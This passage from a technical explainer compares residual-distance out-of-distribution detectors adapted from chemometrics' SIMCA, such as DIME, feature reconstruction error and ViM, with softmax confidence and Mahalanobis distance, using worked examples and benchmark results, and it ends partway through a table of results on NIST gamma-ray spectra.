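where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is exactly SIMCA's residual distance, with features in place of a spectrum. The general formula doesn't settle how to combine the distances from several classes. Taking the smallest one would follow SIMCA. (Ndiour and colleagues write the error in terms of $T$ and $T^\dagger$ so that the same formula also covers nonlinear methods such as kernel PCA.)

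The choice between global and per-class subspaces can determine whether an outlier is detected. Suppose that features have three dimensions, that class A is centred at (5, 0, 0) and class B at (−5, 0, 0), and that both vary mainly along the second axis. A global model with two components keeps the first axis, which separates the classes, and the second, along which they vary. A new input at (0, 1, 0) lies on this plane, so its residual is zero even though it is halfway between the classes and belongs to neither. If each class instead has its own one-component model, the input's residual is 5 from both.

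Real classes also differ in shape. Ndiour and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits from 0 to 3, with only three features in its penultimate layer so that they could plot them. One class spread mainly in a different direction from the others. They used per-class models in their detection tests and recommend them when the classes form well-separated clusters like these. They see a use for global models when there are many classes with few examples each, or no class labels.

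### ViM

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the residual with the classifier's own scores. ViM stands for virtual-logit matching. The method invents an extra class, "none of these", and turns the residual into a logit for it:

1. Find the point $o$ in feature space where all the classifier's logits are zero, or as close to zero as possible, and measure every feature vector from there.
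2. Find the $D$ directions that hold most of the training data's sum of squares around $o$. They span one global subspace.
3. Let $r(x)$ be the length of the part of $h(x)-o$ that lies outside this subspace.
4. Compute a scaling constant $\alpha$ from a sample of training inputs, by dividing the sum of their largest logits by the sum of their residuals:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_k z_k(x_i)}{\sum_i r(x_i)}$$

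5. Add $\alpha\, r(x)$ to the list of logits and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class is the novelty score:

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k} + e^{\alpha r(x)}}$$

The scaling is necessary because softmax is very sensitive to the size of its inputs. If residuals were typically 0.1 and the largest logits typically 10, the extra class would never get a noticeable probability. Scaling by $\alpha$ makes the extra logit as large, on average, as the largest real one.

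Suppose that the largest logit in the training data averages 4 and the residual averages 2, so that $\alpha$ is 2. The photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse would then score as follows:

| Logits | Residual | Extra logit | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 8, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.02 |

The score depends on both the residual and the logits, so an average residual gives a high score when all the logits are low but a low score when one logit is high enough. The score is not a calibrated probability that an input is novel, since a training image with logits of 4, 0 and 0 and an average residual would score 0.49. Users have to set a threshold from known inputs.

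Wang and colleagues show that ranking inputs by this score is the same as ranking them by

$$\alpha\, r(x) - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The second term is large when the logits are large, so ViM also uses information that softmax confidence discards. Subtracting 10 from all three logits in the table's second row would leave the softmax confidence at 0.67 but raise the ViM score from 0.83 to almost 1.

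### How much of SIMCA remains

The three methods keep the residual distance and change most of what surrounds it in SIMCA:

| | SIMCA | DIME | Feature reconstruction error | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspaces | One per class | One for all data | Either | One for all data |
| Distances start from | Class mean | Zero | Mean, in ordinary PCA | Point where logits vanish |
| Score distance | In most variants | Separate option | Separate likelihood in 2020, dropped in 2022 | None |
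| Acceptance limit | Usually from an assumed distribution | Percentile of validation distances | None | Accepts 95% of validation inputs |

Feature reconstruction error with per-class subspaces is the closest method to SIMCA, but it has no rule for accepting or rejecting an input. Ndiour and colleagues only measured how well the error ranks known and novel inputs, so anyone deploying it needs to add a limit on the error, and a percentile like DIME's would work.

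In 2020, Ndiour and colleagues applied a measure very similar to the score distance to neural networks. They fitted a normal distribution to each class inside its subspace and computed the likelihood of new features, which falls as the score distance grows. They added the reconstruction error to catch novel inputs that look ordinary inside the subspace. They described the two scores as complementary and planned to combine them. In the 2022 paper, they presented the residual alone as simpler and requiring less computation, since it needs no further modelling inside the subspace.

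Sjögren and Trygg tried combining the two distances as the root of their summed squares, with and without rescaling, and as the minimum, maximum or product of their percentiles. None of these combinations helped in preliminary experiments, which the paper does not describe in detail. This is surprising because a weighted combination did best in Vanden Branden and Hubert's simulation, although that simulation included no new classes. DIME's score distance is also global and omits the mean, so it does not measure how far an input is from the centre of any class.

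The papers on the method make only limited claims that it derives from chemometrics, and neither of the Intel papers cites SIMCA. Wang and colleagues liken their residual to the Intel reconstruction error. They describe that error as nonlinear, but Ndiour and colleagues tested both linear and nonlinear versions.

Sjögren's doctoral thesis, *Synergies between Chemometrics and Machine Learning* (2021), describes adapting "a method common in chemometrics" into DIME so that neural networks can detect outliers. The patent application traces the method to PLS and cites Svante Wold's work on PCA and PLS, but neither it nor the DIME paper mentions SIMCA as a classification method. There is a link through a commercial program also called SIMCA. Its preferred diagnostic is DModX, a scaled residual distance, according to nirs4all-methods' *pls_diagnostic_dmodx*, which cites a handbook that Trygg co-wrote.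 DIME's closest documented predecessor is therefore this kind of process monitoring, which uses the same two distances as SIMCA classification.

Sjögren has said that the two fields exchange few ideas (Söderbergh, 2021, *Old lessons in chemometry can improve modern AI*). That may be why the Intel group arrived at SIMCA's residual without citing it.

### Which layer, and how many directions

The choice of layer affects how much room there is for a residual at all. Ndiour and colleagues measured this on a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many directions they needed to hold 99.5% of the variance of all the training features:

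| Layer | Dimensions | Needed for 99.5% | Left for the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | 512 | 29 | 483 |
| Further back | 256 | 239 | 17 |
| Furthest back | 512 | 463 | 49 |

Near the output, the training features span only 85 of the 512 dimensions, so any component in the other 427 directions is one that no training image produced. In the earlier layers, the training features fill nearly all the dimensions, so a flat subspace leaves out little. Ndiour and colleagues suggest that features there follow more complicated, curved shapes.

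An earlier layer sometimes works better than the last. On CIFAR images, Sjögren and Trygg got slightly better typical results from the second-last block of their network than from the last, and the worst from early blocks. The exception was badly cropped images, which the first block detected best. In the patent application, detection peaked at the eighth of eleven blocks in a classifier of cats and dogs. ViM can't use an earlier layer, because its residual and logits have to come from the same final features.

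Many layers produce a grid of vectors instead of one, so the user also has to decide how to pool them. A layer with 64 filters on a 7 × 7 grid produces 3,136 numbers for each image. DIME averages each filter's outputs over the grid, which leaves 64 numbers. This makes the subspace much easier to fit but discards where in the image each pattern appeared. For text, Sjögren and Trygg either scored each word separately or took the largest value of each feature across the sentence.

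There is no settled rule for how many directions to keep. Sjögren and Trygg compared keeping 90%, 95%, 99%, 99.9% and 100% of the sum of squares, and 99% gave the best and most consistent results. Keeping 100% was the worst choice, and it leaves only rounding error as the residual if the training features span the whole space.

Even a model that holds 99% of the variance in the features can have too few components. In another experiment from the patent application, a network predicted jet engine failures from 21 sensors, and Trygg and Sjoegren simulated broken sensors by setting their output to zero. The first 36 components held 99.99% of the variance, but reliable detection required components with much smaller variances. A model that held 99.999% worked well. With too many components, the detector began to reject normal readings.

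Ndiour and colleagues chose their 2020 settings using Tiny ImageNet, an image collection that stood in for novel inputs and did not appear in the final tests. Chemometricians would call this compliant tuning, and it can be biased in the same way. Wang and colleagues instead fixed the number of directions at 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for smaller ones, and found that results changed little over a wide range of values.

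### Training data, storage and running time

Per-class subspaces need enough examples of each class. As with the laboratory's thirty bottles of olive oil, a few examples can't cover every direction in which a rare class varies, so other members of that class may get large residuals. A global subspace pools the examples of all classes and largely avoids this problem.

Fitting the subspaces may take only a modest amount of data in practice. Ndiour and colleagues refitted theirs with as little as 20% of the CIFAR-100 training set, or about 100 images per class. AUROC usually fell by less than one percentage point, although the 2020 paper also mentions a few drops of more than five. Wang and colleagues fitted ViM's single subspace to 200,000 ImageNet images, or about 200 per class.

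After fitting, the detector only has to store the directions and any means, and can discard the training features. For the 512-dimensional layer above, 29 directions take 14,848 numbers, a trivial amount next to the network's 11 million parameters. Scoring an input is also quick. Because the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared residual as

$$\lVert v \rVert^2 - \lVert U^\top v \rVert^2$$

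where $v$ is the feature vector measured from the chosen centre. The detector needs one multiplication by a small matrix, and never has to compute the reconstruction itself. Sjögren and Trygg consider the extra time negligible compared with running the network, even when the detector runs on an ordinary processor.

Memory use grows with the number of classes if each has its own subspace. For a network with 2,048 features and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, ViM's global subspace of 1,000 directions takes about 2 million numbers to store, the same as the classifier's last layer. Separate subspaces with only 29 directions per class would take about 59 million. Most computers can store that many, but it is a lot for the small devices for which Ndiour and colleagues recommend their method.

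## What can a residual see that softmax confidence cannot, and what does it miss?

Softmax confidence and the residual distance depend on different parts of the same feature vector. A network with three features and two classes is enough to show how they differ. Suppose that its logits are simply the first two features:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=0,\qquad z=Wh+b=(h_1,\,h_2)$$

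The features of class A centre on (3, 0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.1 along the other two. Class B centres on (0, 3, 0) and has its larger spread along the second axis. A global model with two components keeps the plane of the first two axes, so its residual is the absolute value of the third feature. Per-class models with one component each keep only the first axis for class A and only the second for class B.

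The table compares five inputs. The last two columns use whichever class leaves the smaller residual, and the score distance is in standard deviations.

| Input | Softmax confidence | Global residual | Per-class residual | Score distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 0, 3) | 0.98 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (9, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

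The input (3, 0, 0) is a typical member of class A. The other four are unusual, but no single column identifies all of them.

### Directions that the classifier ignores

The input (4, 0, 3) gets a higher confidence than a typical member of class A, although no training input has a third feature anywhere near 3. The third feature does not enter either logit. More generally, if a vector $n$ satisfies $Wn=0$, adding it to the features leaves every logit unchanged:

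$$W(h+n)+b = Wh+b+Wn = Wh+b$$

The vectors with this property make up the null space of $W$. Moving along them can't change softmax confidence or any other score computed from the logits, but it can change the residual, which here rises from 0 to 3.

A last layer with more features than classes always has directions in feature space that don't affect the logits. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) uses the example of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Its 2,048 features feed 1,000 logits, so these directions form a null space of at least 1,048 dimensions.

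Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, turned this into a detector. They first showed that adding null-space noise to an image can change it greatly without changing the network's output. Their score is the share of a vector's length that lies outside the null space. A typical member of class A scores 1, and (4, 0, 3) scores 4/5. They also added a term to the training loss to control this share. With five classes of CIFAR-10 as known and the other five as novel, the score beat several dedicated outlier detectors but lost to three others, including one that uses nearest neighbours. The test may have been easier than it looks, because the features came from a larger network trained on all ten classes.

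Directions that the classifier nearly ignores cause similar trouble. If the third feature entered a logit with a weight of 0.01, a shift of 3 would move that logit by only 0.03. In *FEVER-OOD*, Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both kinds of direction by adding a layer that shrinks the null space and by penalising very small responses during training. With detectors that use the energy score, the same function of the logits that appears in ViM, their changes reduced FPR95 from 33.7% to 28.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 39.3% to 36.5% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This suggests that these directions account for some missed inputs, but most of the misses remained.

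Softmax confidence also stays the same along the direction that raises every logit equally, for example from (3, 0, 0) to (4, 1, 1). Zöngür and colleagues found that in many networks this direction almost coincided with the direction outside the null space to which the last layer responds most weakly. The loss does not depend on this direction, so training does not push the layer to respond to it.

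When there are more classes than features, the null space may disappear. For example, ViT-B/16 is an image network with 768 features, and its logits for the 1,000 ImageNet classes can determine those features completely. Softmax confidence still reduces the logits to one number. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* points out that, at any given input, only one direction of small movement in feature space changes that number to first order, and the other 767 don't. But the sensitive direction differs from input to input, so a larger movement along one of the other 767 can still change the confidence.

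A residual may not catch what the logits miss. In the example, the classifier ignores the same axis along which the training features vary little, but the classifier's weights determine which direction it ignores, and the training features determine which direction has low variance. Zöngür and colleagues see no theoretical reason for the two to match, and report that trained networks do not align them. If both classes had a standard deviation of 3 along the third axis, the global model would keep that axis as a component, and (4, 0, 3) would rightly have an ordinary residual.

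They also offer a reason why ignored directions should help with detection. Training pushes the features of all inputs, including novel ones, towards the known class directions, so novel inputs resemble known classes along those directions. The ignored directions are not subject to this pressure and behave more like the outputs of a random network, which still vary with the input. In their tests, the ignored directions helped most with far-OOD inputs. For near-OOD inputs, they got better results by removing these directions and using a score based on the logits.

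### Directions inside the subspace

The residual has the opposite blind spot. If the columns of $U$ span the principal subspace, any change inside it has the form $Uc$, and

$$(I-UU^\top)\,Uc = Uc - Uc = 0$$

so the residual stays the same. Such a change usually does alter the logits. Moving from (3, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 0) lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.50 but leaves the global residual at 0.

Per-class models catch (2, 2, 0), like the earlier input halfway between two classes. A global model can miss outliers in more directions as the number of classes grows, since its subspace may need up to $K-1$ directions to separate the centres of $K$ classes. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weak results of global residuals on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. These species differ only subtly from ImageNet's classes, and a global residual does not depend on which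 class the input resembles.

Softmax confidence already provides part of what per-class models add. For example, it also flags (2, 2, 0). *A Canary in the Neural Mine* measured this overlap for the task of detecting a classifier's mistakes. Its method computes a residual vector for each input, then measures its distance to the residuals of training images, either from the predicted class (the per-class version) or from all classes (the global version). On ViT-B/16, the per-class version's AUROC was 5.6 percentage points higher than the global version's, but the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points once the score was combined with softmax confidence. The choice still mattered on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. There, the per-class version improved on softmax confidence for every network, while the global version made the results worse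 for ViT-B/16. The experiment tested mistakes on known classes, so the overlap could differ for new ones. In the example, the per-class residual adds something for inputs like (4, 1, 0), which neither softmax confidence nor the global residual flags.

As in the SIMCA example, (9, 0, 0) passes the residual tests, and only the score distance flags it. It also has the highest softmax confidence in the table.

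### Confidence far from the training data

A theorem by Hein and colleagues shows that inputs like (9, 0, 0) are not an oddity of the example. It covers ReLU networks, whose activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input $x$ moves outward as $\alpha x$, with $\alpha$ growing, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each logit is a straight-line function of $\alpha$:

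$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the confidence tends to 1. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slope vectors $v_k$ in any region, a condition they consider very weak. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only increases the distance at which the confidence approaches 1.

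This is not true of all classifiers. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, which compute their logits from the distances to training points, give every class almost the same probability far from the data. They note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the data.

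The last features of a ReLU network also become straight-line functions of $\alpha$, so the residual normally grows without limit. It does not grow if the features move outward within the principal subspace, as from (3, 0, 0) to (9, 0, 0). A detector without a score distance can therefore accept an input that is arbitrarily far from the training data.

### Mahalanobis distance contains both SIMCA distances

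The Mahalanobis distance is a distance from a mean that takes account of how much the training data vary in each direction. If $y_i$ is an input's position along principal component $i$, measured from the mean, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along that component, the squared distance splits into two sums:

$$\Delta^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}=\underbrace{\sum_{i\le A}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}}_{\text{score distance}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i>A}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}}_{\text{weighted residual}}$$

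The sum over the first $A$ components is SIMCA's squared score distance $h$. The remaining terms form a residual that weights each direction by the inverse of its variance. If all the discarded directions have the same variance, this residual equals the squared residual $q$ divided by that variance.

A classifier with several classes can use this distance in different ways. Each class can have its own mean and covariance (the matrix of variances and correlations), or the classes can have separate means but share one covariance, or a single mean and covariance can describe all the training data. In the example, the squared distances to the nearest mean are:

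| Input | Covariance for each class | Shared covariance | One mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 3) | 901 | 902 | 903 |
| (4, 1, 0) | 101 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 401 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| (9, 0, 0) | 36 | 71 | 44 |

For three normally distributed features, 95% of class members fall below 7.81. With a covariance for each class, all four inputs are far above this limit. A shared covariance averages the spread of A and B, as if both classes varied widely along both axes, so (4, 1, 0) falls below the limit and (2, 2, 0) only just exceeds it. With one mean for all the data, (2, 2, 0) looks ordinary because it lies between the two classes.

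Lee and colleagues had made the shared-covariance version popular in 2018, and justified it as a form of classification confidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, investigated why it worked so well despite its unrealistic assumption. They took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, used photographs of house numbers as novel inputs, and computed the distance from only some of the 512 principal components:

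| Components used | AUROC for novelty |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.9% |
| 1 to 9 | 88.1% |
| 10 to 512 | 94.1% |
| All 512, without dividing by variance | 89.3% |

The low-variance components alone matched the full distance at detection, although they were almost useless for classification. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy from components 1 to 9 and only 20.5% from the other 503. Nine directions are enough to separate the centres of ten classes, which may be why the other components add so little to classification.

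Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the Mahalanobis distance works mainly by using information the classifier does not need. In support of this, the version with one mean and covariance for all the data also scored 93.9%. House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, so the test may have contained few inputs that, like (2, 2, 0), lie between classes.

Since the two scores appeared to use different information, they also combined the distance with ODIN, an improved form of softmax confidence. The combination usually detected more novel images, even of kinds not used to tune it. One exception was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where adding ODIN lowered AUROC from 85.1% to 70.0%.

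A plain residual adds up squared deviations with equal weight, but the discarded directions can differ greatly in variance, so ordinary variation in a few of them can hide an unusual value in one that normally varies little. *MaRS* (2026) examined a residual space fitted to microscope images of tumours and found over 90% of its variance in fewer than a third of its components. Relative to the known images, images from a different collection deviated 1.64 times as much in the remaining components as in the high-variance ones.

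An ordinary distance from the class centre can hide even more. The SIMCA sample (1, 0.5, 0) was the closest to the centre but had the largest residual. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) describes the same problem for nearest-neighbour distances and links it to neural collapse, in which training squeezes each class towards a single point.

However, dividing by the variance fails if the training features don't vary at all in some direction, because the variance there is zero. This would happen in 427 directions of the 512-dimensional layer that Ndiour and colleagues measured. Sjögren and Trygg point out that a score distance avoids this problem, since every component inside the subspace has some variance. The plain residual also avoids it because it involves no division.

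### Neither score measures novelty itself

The Mahalanobis distance catches all four unusual inputs in the example, but it would not catch a new class whose features fell around (3, 0, 0). Li and colleagues produced such a case by training a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then testing it on dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Softmax confidence can't solve this problem either, because the logits are computed from the same features.

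The analogy with chemometrics is weaker here. A spectrometer records the same wavelengths regardless of which classes the analyst is modelling, so a new adulterant may still affect the spectrum. A network learns features to separate its training classes, and may discard the information that would reveal a new class.

Li and colleagues conclude that neither unusual features nor doubt about the label is the same as novelty. A small network they trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, with confidences that overlapped completely with those for real trucks.

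To estimate how much of the error in feature methods is avoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate known features from novel ones. No real detector has the novel examples needed to do this. Even the oracle made many errors on hard datasets, and they call these errors irreducible. That is a little too strong, because a distance is a nonlinear function of the features and can detect novel inputs that surround the known ones, which a linear classifier can't.

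The oracle still did much better than the Mahalanobis distance, and the gap depended largely on which directions the distance used. Li and colleagues recomputed the distance using only the leading principal components of the known and novel features combined, and chose the number of components that worked best. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best components for one novel dataset did not suit others. For one image network, the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes absent from ImageNet's standard 1,000, worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist species.

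The choice of weights raises the same difficulty. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance of a ResNet-50's features with one that treats all directions alike, and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. But Kamoi and Kobayashi had found that dropping the weights lowered detection by more than four points on house numbers. No fixed weighting was best for both, and a user who doesn't know what novel inputs will look like can't tell which to choose.

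Combining the two scores does not remove these problems. ViM and a sum of Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence both helped on textures for many networks, but neither consistently beat the separate scores on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. A combination can help with inputs like (4, 0, 3), but neither score detects the dogs that looked like cats.

Adding an explicit "other" class has the same weakness that Vitale and colleagues described for SIMCA. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

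They also make the point with probabilities. How likely an input is to be novel depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{novel})}{p(x\mid\text{known})}$$

and a model of the known data says nothing about the numerator. In one of their examples, known values follow a normal distribution around 0 and novel values one around 2, both with variance 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally far from the known mean, so a distance gives them the same score. The ratio is about 7.4 at 2 but only 0.0025 at −2.

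This is a good reason not to read a distance as the probability that an input is novel. It is a weaker objection to using the distance as a filter with a fixed false rejection rate, as in rigorous SIMCA tuning, although Li and colleagues' results show how many novel inputs such a filter can miss.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) partly answers them by showing that some apparent failures come from mistakes in the test. In one test on scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, worse than guessing. The supposedly novel class, memos, had been part of the training data, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, AUROC rose to 91.1%.

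This mistake probably does not explain the failures that Li and colleagues found. Their network had never trained on dogs, and Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of known and novel datasets and found the warning sign in only one, which he attributes to that pair's difficulty. He also found much the same gap between detectors and an oracle, in his case a linear classifier given labelled novel examples. Across 19 settings without the mistake, the oracle reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted only to known data matched it.

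## What happened when the two were first tested side by side?

Softmax confidence and the residual distance miss different inputs, so the result of a comparison depends heavily on which novel inputs the testers choose. The two groups that first applied the residual to neural networks both compared it with softmax confidence, using small images and networks modest by today's standards. The residual did better on average in both studies, but its lead could have been chance in the first and depended on which layer was used in the second.

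### DIME on clothes, small photographs and text

Sjögren and Trygg first tested DIME on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. They left out sandals, sneakers and ankle boots and trained a small network on the other seven categories. The network correctly labelled 90.2% of test pictures from those seven. Their novel inputs were the shoes, handwritten digits, two kinds of random noise, and blurred or cropped versions of ordinary clothing pictures.

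They then trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, which reached accuracies of 95% and 81%. For both, the novel inputs were noise, blurred pictures, badly cropped pictures padded with black, and photographs of textures. For text, they trained a part-of-speech tagger on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English, and tested it on tweets and on phrases of random words from the Treebank's vocabulary.

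Each method's score was the area under its precision–recall curve. Recall is the share of novel inputs that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its rejections that are novel. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. In the earlier example of ten inputs ranked by softmax confidence, the detector's precision as it reaches each of the four novel inputs is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, which averages 0.85. Guessing gives an area equal to the share of novel inputs in the test, here 0.40, so the same score can be good in one test and poor in another.

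DIME had the best average of the seven methods that Sjögren and Trygg compared:

| Method | DIME's average lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.002 | 0.168 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one mean | 0.055 | 0.557 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.060 | 0.088 |
| Score distance | 0.074 | 0.106 |
| Mahalanobis distance, class means | 0.191 | 0.019 |
| The same, with slightly altered inputs | 0.238 | below 0.001 |

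Monte Carlo dropout runs each input through the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is. It nearly matched DIME, but needed 30 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and tests whether they favor one method. Because the test uses ranks, a small average lead can have a lower p-value than a larger one. If DIME and softmax confidence were equally good, results favoring one method this strongly or more would occur about 9% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. The evidence is probably weaker than a p-value of 0.09 would normally mean, because the test assumes the results are independent, and all of the roughly 20 results came from only four trained networks.

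The results also varied widely around the average. On Fashion-MNIST, softmax confidence failed on one of the two kinds of noise, while DIME had no such failure. Most of the distance-based methods scored above 0.95 on the shoes but only between 0.61 and 0.73 on the handwritten digits, although a digit looks much less like a shirt than a shoe does. On CIFAR-100, DIME did worse than softmax confidence on the blurred and cropped pictures. Softmax confidence scored above 0.83 on both kinds of damage in both CIFAR collections.

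Those losses matter less if the aim is to find new classes, since blurring a picture of a dog doesn't change its class. Softmax confidence may have done well because the damage made the classifier unsure of its labels, which is what softmax confidence measures best. But noise isn't a new class either, so DIME's successes on noise are equally weak evidence that it can detect new classes. Only the shoes came from classes that Sjögren and Trygg had deliberately withheld, as a chemist testing SIMCA would do.

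DIME's advantage was clearest on text. When the detectors scored each word separately, DIME reached at least 0.80 on tweets, compared with 0.66 for softmax confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel had measured only 0.41 for softmax confidence on the same kind of task, and Sjögren and Trygg suggest that their tagger did better because it learned from more varied text. The Mahalanobis distances all failed on tweets.

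Scoring whole sentences raised DIME to 0.93 on tweets. On random phrases it scored only 0.59, and no other method passed 0.50. Random phrases may have been so hard because their words were all familiar and only the order was wrong, and pooling the features across a sentence discards most of the word order.

The choice of settings probably helped DIME a little. Sjögren and Trygg kept 99% of the sum of squares in every comparison, which was the best of the five settings they tried on the same data. But the method that came last in the table did so even though they chose its best setting separately for each test.

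### The Intel results, layer by layer

Ndiour and colleagues used larger differences between known and novel images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and took the novel images from another of these collections or from LSUN, which contains photographs of scenes. The table shows AUROC in percent for softmax confidence and for the feature reconstruction error at three layers, with a separate linear subspace for each class:

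| Known | Novel | Softmax | Layer nearest the output | Middle layer | Layer furthest back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 74.3 | 79.3 | 93.2 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 84.7 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.4 | 96.7 | 48.5 | 77.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 94.0 | 95.3 | 65.2 | 95.3 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 94.2 | 85.2 |
| House numbers | Scenes | 92.5 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 90.1 |

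With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the residual beat softmax confidence at every layer, by up to 19 points. With CIFAR-10, the residual was a good detector at one layer but useless one layer earlier.

An AUROC of 48.5% means that a random house number image had a larger residual than a random CIFAR-10 image slightly less than half the time, which is no better than chance. A score far below 50% would mean that the novel images were systematically closer to the subspaces than the known images were. Rejecting small residuals instead of large ones would turn a score of 20% into 80%, but nobody would know to do this without having already seen the novel images.

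The middle layer did contain useful information, since a Mahalanobis distance computed there scored 86.4% on the same house numbers, and the reconstruction error from kernel PCA, which can follow curved shapes, scored 92.4%. The failure therefore seems to come from using a flat subspace and an unweighted residual at a layer where the training features fill 239 of the 256 dimensions. Kernel PCA beat the linear version in five of the six tests at each of the two earlier layers, but the linear version was better in all six at the layer nearest the output.

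Using the layer nearest the output for every row of the table, the residual beats softmax confidence by an average of 4.8 points. The lead falls to 1.2 points with the layer furthest back, and with the middle layer the residual trails by about 6. Picking the best layer in each row gives an average lead of 7.3 points, but someone deploying the detector has to choose a layer before any novel input arrives, and the best choice differs from row to row.

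Choosing the layer after seeing the results would favour the residual even if it had no real advantage. If each of three layers had an independent 50% chance of beating softmax confidence on a dataset, at least one would beat it seven times out of eight. Softmax confidence gets no similar benefit because it has no layer to choose.

This objection doesn't overturn the Intel result, because the layer nearest the output, which is the natural one to choose in advance, beat softmax confidence in all six rows. However, the lead was only 1.3 points in one row, and the six rows come from three networks. All of the novel images also differed obviously from the known ones. No row tests a new kind of animal against a network trained on animals, which would be closer to the hard cases where novel and known features overlap.

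Ndiour and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the authentication of olive oil. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, fitted one linear subspace to its features for defect-free products of one kind, and used the residual to find defective ones. On MVTec, a collection of 15 kinds of objects and surfaces, the average AUROC was 98.4%, ranging from 95.7% for pills to 100% for carpets, leather and bottles. PatchCore, a more elaborate detector that stores features from many training images, averaged 99.1%. On photographs of magnetic tiles, the residual scored 99.2% and PatchCore 97.9%. Softmax confidence can't detect defects in a test like this, because with only one class the softmax probability is always 1.

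### Gamma-ray spectra at NIST

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have since taken DIME back to chemistry. They use prompt gamma-ray activation analysis (PGAA), which bombards a sample with neutrons and records the energies of the gamma rays its atoms emit. The spectrum contains information about nearly every element in the sample. In *Encoding PGAA Spectra as Images for Material Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mahynski, Sheen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify materials from such spectra and proposed adding out-of-distribution tests to detect materials missing from the training set.

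*Classifying 1D Spectra with Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs)* (Mahynski, 2024) is a worked example that uses 304 spectra of ten kinds of material, including lubricating oil, biomass, and coal and coke. Each spectrum has 2,631 energy channels, and the code converts it into a square image in which each pixel combines the readings from two channels. This allowed Mahynski to reuse MobileNet, an image network already trained on ImageNet. Mahynski kept its 3.2 million parameters fixed and trained only a new last layer, with 10,250 parameters.

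PyChemAuth, Mahynski's free software package, places an outlier detector in front of an ordinary classifier. As Mahynski describes it, the combination works in four steps:

1. Fit the detector to training samples from the known classes.
2. Remove the training samples that the detector flags, and train the classifier on the rest. If the classifier is a finished network, skip this step.
3. Run the detector on each new sample, and label the sample "unknown" if the detector flags it.
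4. Otherwise, let the classifier choose one of the known labels.

Because the detector is replaceable, Mahynski could try several with the same network and spectra. Carbon powder, phosphate rock and zircaloy (a zirconium alloy) had fewer than ten spectra each and served as the novel classes. The test set contained 61 spectra from known classes and 5 from novel ones. The energy detector uses the energy score that appears in ViM.

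| Detector | Known spectra wrongly rejected | Novel spectra rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, default 5% limit | 2 of 61 | 4 of 5 |
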